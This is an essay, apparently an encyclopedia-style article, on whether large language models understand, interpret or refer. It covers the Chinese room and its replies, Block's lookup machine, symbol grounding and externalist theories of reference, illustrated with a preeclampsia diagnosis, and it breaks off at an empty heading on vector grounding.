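# Whether AI systems understand, interpret or know, and who decides what their outputs mean

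## What it means to ask whether a machine understands

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists debate whether, and in what sense, an artificial system can understand something such as a language, a disease or a proof. Since about 2020 the debate has mostly been about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. People also say that AI systems know facts and interpret scans or documents, but these claims are separate from the claim that they understand. Another question, which concerns people at least as much as machines, is who decides what a machine's output means.

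A medical case helps keep these apart. Suppose a doctor sees a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The doctor types this into an LLM, which outputs a diagnosis of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The doctor is hypothetical, based on an example in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), but the findings come from a real prompt. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, small Anthropic model, in an unfinished sentence about the one further symptom worth asking about. The model's most likely continuation was "visual disturbances", which a doctor who suspected preeclampsia would also ask about.

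For Queloz and Beckmann, whether a model understands a disease depends on whether it has grasped how the causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or merely repeats medical language. Knowing that a diagnosis is right is different. On the traditional view, someone knows that a patient has preeclampsia if they believe it and the belief is true, justified and not right merely by luck. A person can meet those conditions with very little understanding. A receptionist who reads the confirmed diagnosis in the file knows what the patient has, but may have no idea how the disease works. It is also possible to understand preeclampsia thoroughly, as an obstetrician does, and not yet know whether a particular patient has it.

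The findings can also be read in more than one way, since pain on the upper right and raised liver enzymes also fit a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. Interpreting them means settling on one reading when others are possible, and it isn't obvious that the model did this rather than produce a word that often follows such a list. People must then interpret the word on the screen. The doctor may take it as a diagnosis, while the hospital takes the same word as a prompt for further tests and the company that sells the model takes it as text for which it accepts no responsibility.

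### How a language model arrives at its answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the network first maps each input token to a list of numbers, its embedding, and then revises these lists layer by layer. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, whose central mechanism is attention. For each token, a layer mixes in information from the other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the numbers for "it" include information from "class". After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next given all the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", "be" should be the most probable. The program appends a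 likely token to the text and runs the whole computation again, so even a long medical opinion is produced one token at a time.

A language model learns to produce text from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in predicting the next token of a huge body of text, often trillions of words from books, websites and articles. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers therefore train it further on curated prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. All of this training depends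 on people, who wrote the text, composed the examples, ranked the answers and chose the problems.

Describing a model as predicting tokens, without mentioning diseases, does not show that it cannot understand a disease. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for something other than predicting text. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. A school may train its pupils only to pass an examination, but that does not settle what they can do afterwards. Rejecting the inference does not show that models understand, however. A system that answers correctly may be exploiting shallow regularities in its training text, and Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to the phrasing of a task can make a model's performance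 collapse.

### Which system, and what is there to understand?

So the question has to be about a particular system and a particular subject, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from leaving both vague. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose putting every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. In the doctor's case, T might be the word "preeclampsia", the disease, or this patient's condition. A model could do well on the word and badly on the patient's condition. The relevant notion of understanding may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language may be different in kind from understanding a person.

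S is just as ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify it. A base system is a general technique or class of systems, as when someone asks whether LLMs understand language. A trained system is a particular product of training with frozen weights, such as a given version of GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained system together with resources it uses while running, such as a search engine, a database, or a person's instructions. In a distributed system, the trained system and its resources count as one unit, and the understanding need not reside in either part. One can ask similar questions about people, such as whether the graduates of some institute understand first-order logic when they have pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands consciousness, which is not a question about any single scientist.

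Whether an AI system understands a logic puzzle can depend on which system is meant. Suppose that GPT-4 keeps failing a certain kind of seating puzzle on its own but succeeds when a person leads it through the steps: first list who may not sit together, then place the guest with the fewest options, and so on. (Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.) If success on the puzzles is the test, the trained system, GPT-4 alone, does not understand them, but the embedded system, GPT-4 with a person to prompt it, does. One can also say that GPT-4 and the person understand the puzzles as a unit, which could be true even if the person would have lost track of the constraints without the machine. One model's results on one kind of puzzle are almost no evidence about the base system, LLMs as a class.

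The second and third descriptions fit the same events but assign credit differently, so the scheme needs care. If the prompts broke up the problem, it is rather generous to say that the model understands it "with help", as it would be to say this of a pupil whose tutor had dictated all but the last line. Chen and colleagues advise narrowing S or T until the claim fits the evidence. This is sound advice, but it does not settle how to divide credit among the contributors to a joint success. In practice, many products that look like a single trained system pass each query to one of several models or tools, so an outsider may not be able to tell which level the question applies to.

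The doctor and her model raise the same problem. She examined the patient, chose which findings to type in, and will decide whether the answer makes sense. If the patient gets the right treatment, the doctor and model together may have understood the case, but it can still be unclear whether the model did. Someone who holds that a machine's work counts as cognition only because people supervise and interpret it is attributing cognition to the distributed system of people and model, but not to the trained model alone.

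Even when people agree on what S and T are, they may disagree about what would show that S understands T. Chen and colleagues describe two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, ignoring air resistance. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, because she thinks understanding consists (at least partly) in good performance. Another prefers EQUATION, because he thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, and EQUATION includes the relationship between distance and time, which the table leaves implicit at best. The scientists agree on all the facts but disagree about what understanding is, a question with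 several competing answers, so a higher score for either program would not resolve their dispute.

### What the words are about

A diagnosis is about something, namely a disease and this woman's body. Philosophers call this property intentionality. The term is unfortunate because it has no special connection with intending to do things. An intention is about a future action, but a belief or a regret is about something in the same way. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The object doesn't have to exist. Speaks (2007), in an article of the same title, points out that the name "Zeus" purports to be about someone, and counts as a case of intentionality although there is no Zeus.

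Maps and instruments have intentionality too. Speaks mentions the blue stripe on his map of South Bend, Indiana, which is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of his car's fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. But the stripe seems to be about the river only because people drew it and read it that way. Its intentionality is derived, which means we explain it by the intentionality of something else, in this case the thoughts of the people who make and use maps. Original intentionality needs no such explanation, and the usual view is that if anything has it, thoughts do.

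On this view, a machine's answers resemble the stripe. Dennett and Haugeland imagine putting an encyclopedia into a computer and adding a system that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were talking to someone, but the meaning of the answers would still be a by-product of how people use the device. This 1987 example is close to how people now use LLMs, but the two differ in authorship, which matters for the doctor. According to *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentences of a book derive their intentionality from the author and the reader who interpret them. An encyclopedia's authors meant what they wrote about preeclampsia. The answer on the doctor's screen has a reader, and it draws on what many people wrote about preeclampsia, but none of them wrote that answer about that patient.

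Another example that Dennett and Haugeland discuss shows more clearly how much depends on the users. A drinks machine built in the United States contains a device that accepts quarters and enters a certain physical state when one goes in. One may say that this state means "a quarter is here". If a worthless metal disc produces the same state, the device has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight, size and metal as the quarter. Both coins produce the same state as before, but it now counts as correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and as mistaken when a US quarter does. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, its owners and users now have different purposes, and those purposes determine what the state is about and when it is an error.

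Some philosophers, including Dennett and Haugeland, reject the distinction between such devices and ourselves. They think the most promising approach is to treat mental states as representations and to deny that these states have an original intentionality that sentences and maps lack. That would remove one reason for ranking the doctor's thought about preeclampsia above the machine's output, but not the others. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality", argues that he fails to show, for the contents of thoughts, either that there is no original intentionality or that humans have only the derived kind.

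An LLM fits neither the map nor the coin device neatly. Its output has derived intentionality at least in the sense that readers take "preeclampsia" to be about preeclampsia. But engineers built the coin device to have a state that stands for quarters, whereas training produced the patterns of numbers inside an LLM, and nobody assigned a meaning to any particular one. If one of those patterns is about the disease, it isn't simply because a designer intended it to be.

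### Three attitudes to the question

Queloz and Beckmann sort the participants in the current debate into three camps. Anthropomorphisers, among them the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, freely apply words such as "understand" to LLMs. Deflationists, among whom they count the linguists Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender, hold that one should describe these systems in statistical or mathematical terms instead. Indifferentists regard the question as idle because, if a model produces the outputs we want, it does not much matter how. Queloz and Beckmann remark that people practise this third position more often than they defend it in print.

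Their case against the last two camps returns to the doctor, who has to decide how far to trust the model's answer. If she treats the model purely as a pattern-matcher, as the deflationist advises, she still has to tell whether it is matching the causal structure of the disease or superficial cues, because only the former deserves her trust. She can't tell from test results either, because a model that uses shortcuts can also score 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. She could check how it has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she doesn't yet know. She therefore has to ask what goes on inside the model that would carry over to a new case. Whatever she looks for there, such as sensitivity to causes or answers that cohere with one another, will be something philosophers already treat as a mark of understanding, so she is using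 the concept even if she avoids the word.

The step about similar cases seems sound to me, because the doctor cannot determine from past scores alone which of them are relevant to her patient.

The final step is more open to dispute. A deflationist can accept every distinction the doctor draws and still object to the word "understands", because it creates expectations that hold for people but may fail for models, such as the expectation that anyone who can explain a procedure can also carry it out. Queloz and Beckmann concede this, and make the same complaint against the anthropomorphisers. But they want to keep the word and revise what one may infer from it, so their position is closer to a careful deflationist's than the labels suggest.

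An indifferentist can reply that doctors rely on blood-pressure cuffs every day without asking what the cuffs understand, and require only a good record. But a cuff measures one quantity over a range its makers have tested, whereas the doctor in the example turned to the model because the case puzzled her. The argument against indifference is therefore strongest for unusual cases, where the record doesn't show which past successes are relevant. In routine cases, where the record is long and the new patient plainly resembles earlier ones, the indifferentist may well be right that the doctor doesn't need to ask whether the model understands.

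## The Chinese room argument and its replies

Some philosophers think a computer cannot understand preeclampsia, or anything else, merely by running a program, however good its answers are. If they are right, the doctor can answer her question without testing her model. The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view, the Chinese room, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), decades before anyone had built an LLM.

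### The room and the argument

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Searle did not object to weak AI, his term for using such programs as tools for studying the mind. He rejected strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories and that its program explains how people understand them.

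To test this claim, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols between batches by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those equally well. He understands the English stories but has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it has no understanding of the Chinese stories either, not even the poor understanding he has of German.

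In 1984 Searle set out the general argument in three premises. Slightly simplified from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it goes:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

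A program is formal because it operates on symbols by their shape or some other physical feature, never by their meaning. The content of a thought is what it represents, for instance that the hamburger was burned. The room is meant to support premise 3, since the man has all the form that a program could supply but none of the content.

Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines of a kind and brains think. He also allowed that someone might build a thinking machine, or that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, provided the stuff had the same causal powers as a human brain. But he denied that a machine could think just by running the right program. He compared understanding to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without producing any sugar. He didn't say which powers of the brain produce understanding, so his argument can't be used to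 check whether another machine has them.

### The systems reply

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. They can accept premises 1 and 2, but they deny premise 3, or at least deny that the room supports it, because the man's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about the whole system.

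Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". Searle adds that if a suitable input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand too, since it can also be described as processing information.

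The best rejoinder is that memorising the system doesn't turn the man into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the result to a case of multiple personality. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. Cole adds a case in which one program answers questions in Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and each respondent denies knowing the other's language. If anyone there understands Chinese, it would have to be a further "virtual" mind that the running program creates. It can't be the man, nor can it be the whole system, since that also produces the Korean answers.

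Cole's cases show that the man cannot find out by introspection whether his activity has produced any understanding, but they don't show that it has. A novelist can write an interview in which a character gives her height and describes her breakfast without bringing such a person into existence. Searle's complaint that the systems reply begs the question is fair against someone who says the system must understand because it answers so well. But Searle is offering a proof, so his critics need only claim that the system might understand, and having the man memorise the rule book doesn't rule that out. With an LLM, one could ask the same question about the hardware, the trained network, or the character that the network produces in conversation.

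### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese but think a different machine could. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen, made or eaten them, or have talked to others who have. So, according to the robot reply, we should put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs and let it act in the world. These critics can accept all three premises, and even the conclusion about programs by themselves, and still hold that a program with the right connections to the world would be sufficient for understanding.

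Searle points out that the robot reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then moves the man into the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him, the camera's input is just more symbols to match. In a reply published with Searle's paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a link to the world through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, not that every link would fail. Fodor's objection seems correct, but he admitted that nobody knew what the right kind of link was, so the robot reply remains incomplete without a theory of grounding.

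The brain-simulator reply directly attacks premise 3. Suppose a program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If form this detailed isn't sufficient for understanding, it is hard to see what the speaker has that the program lacks. Searle responds by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse and rules for which valves to open. Chinese answers come out, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings without the causal powers that produce mental states.

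In the original room, Searle could report from his own experience that he understood nothing. With the pipes, he relies mostly on our sense that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. Paul and Patricia Churchland argue that such intuitions are unreliable. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for us to see. Searle faces a harder case if surgeons replace a Chinese speaker's neurons, one at a time, with devices that respond to their neighbours exactly as the originals did. Her conversation doesn't change at any stage. If the devices lack the brain's causal powers, Searle has to say that she gradually or suddenly stops meaning anything by her words, though nothing she says would reveal the change, even to her friends.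 That position is consistent, but much less obvious than the claim that a man with a rule book doesn't know Chinese.

Critics also dispute premise 1. A program by itself may be purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical system whose states cause one another. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle had already replied in 1980 that the same program can run on water pipes or in an English speaker's head, so if it produces understanding in some of these and not in others, something other than the program must make the difference. (He later made the stronger claim that computation exists only relative to an observer.) But his 1980 reply assumes that the pipes don't understand. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on how a system's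 states cause one another, whatever they are made of, will say that the pipes do understand if they share that organisation. The dispute over premise 1 therefore leads back to premise 3.

### The other-minds reply

We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do. According to the other-minds reply, if a computer can pass the same tests, then to be consistent we must judge that it understands too. This threatens the support for premise 3. If good answers entitle us to attribute contents to human minds under premise 2, they also entitle us to attribute contents to whatever is answering in the room, and the room is then no longer an example of form without content.

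Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, which is a separate question from how we know that they do. He thinks what we attribute can't just be computation with the right output, because the room has that and nobody in it understands Chinese. He adds that psychologists take the existence of minds for granted, just as physicists take the existence of physical objects for granted.

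One reply appeals to evolution. Natural selection acts on how animals behave, and Searle accepts that a system with no understanding could behave exactly as we do. Understanding would then have given our ancestors no advantage over creatures that merely processed symbols, so it is puzzling that it evolved. I don't think the puzzle is very deep, because natural selection can favour a mechanism that works even if another would have worked equally well. It favoured hearts, for example, although a mechanical pump can also circulate blood. Understanding might simply be how brains produce intelligent behaviour.

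The more awkward consequence for Searle is that no behavioural test could detect what he calls understanding. The doctor's model could be sensitive to the causes of preeclampsia and still understand nothing in Searle's sense. So even if his argument succeeds, the doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

Asking a model whether it understands doesn't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. It also answered yes when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, and added that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have often written both that such systems understand and that they don't, so a model trained on their writing could produce either answer whether or not it understood anything.

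### A machine that only looks up its answers

The Chinese room argument gives almost no description of the rule book. The book might contain elaborate procedures for parsing sentences and drawing inferences, and a reader may reasonably suspect that following them amounts to some kind of thinking. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives much less reason for this suspicion. Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

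Block's machine stores every conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies like an ordinary, sensible person. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives an example. The judge types "It's so sunny today". The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types its second line, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." When the judge replies "Yes, I lied", the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It only looks up replies in this way. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

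If Block is right, two systems can behave identically in every possible conversation and yet differ in intelligence, because one works out its replies and the other retrieves them. This conclusion is weaker than Searle's view that no program is sufficient for understanding, since Block's example shows at most that one kind of program isn't. Block also imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. One can therefore accept his verdict on the machine and still think that some other program would understand.

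The table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has roughly 10⁸⁰. In McDermott's version, the judge has an hour and can type perhaps 500 characters at a time. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷¹⁶, possible messages of 500 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so suppose the judge never has more than 1,000 messages to choose from, far fewer than in a real conversation, and sends 30 in the hour. The machine needs a stored reply for every sequence of messages the judge might send, which means 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries for the last turn alone. If the judge has ten billion messages to choose from, as ten words with ten alternatives for each would allow, the table reaches 10⁸⁰ entries by the eighth message.

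Nobody could build such a table, but it can still be a counterexample to the view that Block attacks. That view is a claim about what intelligence is, so it should hold for every possible machine, including those that nobody could build. Whether the table can be built does matter if one treats conversation only as evidence of intelligence. McDermott discusses a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never meant to define thinking. On their reading, Turing needed to claim only that any machine that does well in his test in the actual world thinks, and a table that nobody can build is not a counterexample to that claim.

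The size of the table gives the doctor some reassurance. A model that converses sensibly on any subject people raise can't be retrieving every reply, so it must produce many of them by a more compact method. But that method might be a collection of shortcuts, and the model might still have memorised answers to the most common questions. Stored answers could be enough for a textbook case of preeclampsia.

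McDermott also disputes Block's verdict on the machine itself. Suppose someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure then converted it, step by step, into a faster program that looked up every reply. McDermott argues that if the original was intelligent, so is the table, since it is only an optimised version of the same program. This casts doubt on Block's claim that the intelligence must belong to human programmers, because no human would have had to write the replies. It is less clear that the table would inherit the intelligence. The table seems closer to a list of a mathematician's answers than to the mathematician, and reading an answer from such a list doesn't repeat the thinking that produced it.

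### A rule book learned from data

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because it imagines a conversational program so far beyond the technology of the time that it amounted to science fiction. That objection no longer applies now that LLMs converse fluently about almost anything. But Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, whereas the rules an LLM follows come from training.

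Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that this difference is fatal to Searle's argument. In his view, a system understands if it processes information in ways that function like those critical to understanding in the human brain, whether or not it experiences understanding. Searle said that computers have syntax but no semantics. Wright replies that training gives an LLM a map of meanings. As a toy example, he plots animals by lethality and speed, so that a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). An LLM's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings are close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The man in the room has no such map, and Wright thinks the rule book has none either, because it only converts one string of shapes into another.

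Searle could object that such a map relates words only to other words. Wright answers that companies have since connected their models to images, so someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer. In Wright's view, this links the model's word "apple" to the fruit, and so gives the model the aboutness that Searle said computers lack.

The obvious reply is that a learned program is still a program. Searle said that he could have "any formal program you like" in the room, and a trained LLM is one. Once its weights are fixed, it produces the next token through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, which a man could do with pencil and paper. The word "apple" and the photograph would both reach him as columns of numbers. He could calculate that one column was closer to a second than to a third without learning that any of them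 had to do with fruit. Wright's contrast between the LLM and the room therefore depends on imagining an older, hand-written rule book. If the book contains the LLM's weights, the map is in the room too, and the man still doesn't understand Chinese.

So the facts about LLMs don't refute Searle without a theory of meaning. Wright's first argument succeeds if a state can mean "apple" because of its relations to other states, as some philosophers hold, but accepting this means rejecting premise 3. His second argument is a version of the robot reply that uses a phone camera instead of a robot.

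The reply also has a weakness. The man needs about two operations per weight for each token, so with a model of 100 billion weights, at one operation a second, he would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. The case is still logically possible, but the original story is persuasive because we can easily picture a man with a rule book and see that he has understood nothing. Few people have firm intuitions about what might result from millions of years of arithmetic on a hundred billion numbers, and the systems reply and the Churchlands' warning both become more plausible at that scale.

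Learning may also matter for a reason unrelated to the program's form. Searle wrote that any intentionality computers seem to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. Nobody assigned meanings to an LLM's internal states, so for LLMs that explanation has to rely on the users and the people who wrote the training text. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that an adding machine doesn't literally add, since people do the adding with its help. But Dretske thought this was because the machine had the wrong history. On his account, a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning produced it in the right way. Two machines could therefore run the same program, but only the one that had learned it would have states with content.

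If Dretske is right, Searle is correct that no program is sufficient by itself for understanding, but LLMs might still understand some things, depending partly on how they were trained. An LLM in pretraining learns by correcting its predictions about words, so a follower of Dretske would still have to ask whether its states came to carry information about preeclampsia or only about what people write about it.

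## Whether a model's words refer to anything

A word refers when it picks out something in the world, as "Napoleon" picks out a French emperor. When the doctor's model outputs "preeclampsia", the word looks like the name of a disease. If it does refer to that disease, the model's answer is true or false depending on what is happening in the patient's body. Otherwise, the answer is only a string of letters that the doctor reads as a diagnosis, much as she might see a face in a cloud. The worry that such words refer to nothing is older than LLMs, and it arises because a machine that learns from text has only processed words.

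### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves, apart from what people take them to mean. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more unfamiliar symbols, so however long she continues, she never learns which ones refer to a horse or a river. A reader of a Chinese–English dictionary can learn Chinese words from it only because she already knows what the English words refer to.

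Harnad's example resembles Searle's room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the two men were asking different questions. Searle asked whether a machine could understand, while Harnad asked only whether its symbols could have meanings of their own. Harnad thought they could, once engineers had connected them to a network that had learned to recognise things from sensory input.

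An LLM has much more information than a dictionary provides, including the map of meanings that Robert Wright describes. But that map relates words only to other words, so a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the reader of the dictionary.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English-speaking castaways live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but after listening for long enough it can predict how each castaway will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other castaway writes about building a coconut catapult and needs a useful answer. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail,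 because it doesn't know what a coconut is and can't work out what would happen if someone launched one.

The argument behind the story is roughly this:

1. To know what an expression means is to know how it relates to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey.
2. A model trained only on text receives nothing but the forms of expressions.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from forms alone.
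4. Therefore, a model trained only on text can't learn what expressions mean.

Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that LLMs often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, which counts against the prediction about new situations. This doesn't refute the argument, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas an LLM's training text contains a great deal about catapults, ropes and levers. A good answer may only show how much people have written down. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore alter the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages may seem to mean nothing in themselves.

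Some evidence counts against premise 3. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes that screens use for certain colours, then asked it for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, apparently because it had learned from text how colours resemble and differ from one another, and needed only a few examples to match the words to the codes. The codes are only numbers, though, so the result shows that text preserves some of the world's structure, but not that a model's words refer to anything in the world.

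### Words with a history

Bender and Koller's argument is about what a model can learn. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a model's words might refer to things even if the model has learned nothing about them.

Suppose ants at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. If Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. He has done so even though all he has ever read about Peano is one sentence that contained the same mistake. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true.

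Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like this to defend externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people who use his name today are connected to him by such a chain of speakers. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about the stuff they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on one planet and to XYZ on the other.

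If externalism is right, a model's isolation from the world is a much weaker reason to doubt that its words refer to anything. Its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. A model trained on the writing of people whose use of "Napoleon" goes back to Napoleon might then refer to him too, even if it gets his dates wrong. They compare the model to Izzy, an imagined person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to converse normally and wrote that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would agree that he had made a mistake about Peano. But the comparison may be persuasive partly because Izzy is human, and readers easily believe that he means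 it when he writes "Get me out of here!"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already defended a similar conclusion in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They too start from Kripke and stress that what a symbol refers to doesn't depend on its role in a network's calculations. On their view, tracing the numbers inside the doctor's model wouldn't by itself reveal what "preeclampsia" refers to. But they think the standard theories of reference are too closely modelled on human beings and need revising before they apply to machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think the theories may apply as they stand if an LLM counts as a member of a community of speakers. They point out that an LLM converses much as members do, but they don't claim to have proved that it is a member.

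### Whether reference needs an intention

Kripke wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. In his example, someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to object to Mandelkern and Linzen. A speaker who doesn't intend to defer to earlier users doesn't borrow their reference, so her word either gets a new reference or has none. If LLMs have no intentions, their words are closer to the ants' trail than to Luke's message.

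The strength of the objection depends on how demanding the required intention is. Luke can't need an intention to talk about whoever proved incompleteness, since that would pick out Gödel. He also doesn't need to think about reference or linguistic communities, since small children can talk without doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that he needs at most an implicit intention to use the word as his community does, and they leave open whether an LLM could have one.

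Even an intention of that kind is much less than an intention to communicate. In an earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that a model could refer without intending to assert anything, or to persuade or deceive anyone. So the octopus's words could refer even if it lacked the communicative intentions that Bender and Koller require for meaning.

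Other philosophers have tried to replace the intention or do without it, as Millière and Buckner report in their more recent survey. Koch argues that an LLM's design can replace it, because developers build the model to continue the patterns in its training text, which keeps its use of a name in line with past use. Pepp thinks people can pass on a reference by mechanical repetition, without intending anything. Lederman and Mahowald regard LLMs as a cultural technology, like a library, whose outputs get their meaning from the human writing they draw on.

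These proposals are plausible for names that a model goes on using. The intention matters in the aardvark case because people can break with earlier usage, and a system that couldn't do so might not need an intention to keep to it. But LLMs apparently can break with earlier usage. Lederman and Mahowald discuss models that draw a picture with keyboard characters and then make up names for its parts. No chain of earlier speakers leads back to those parts, so the names can't have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting a model with intentions if that gives the most manageable explanation of its behaviour. This may well solve the problem, but it gives up the chief attraction of their view, which was to explain why an LLM's words refer without deciding whether it has a mind. The objection from intentions is therefore stronger for new names than for an established term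 such as "preeclampsia", which the model presumably uses as doctors do.

### The vector grounding problem

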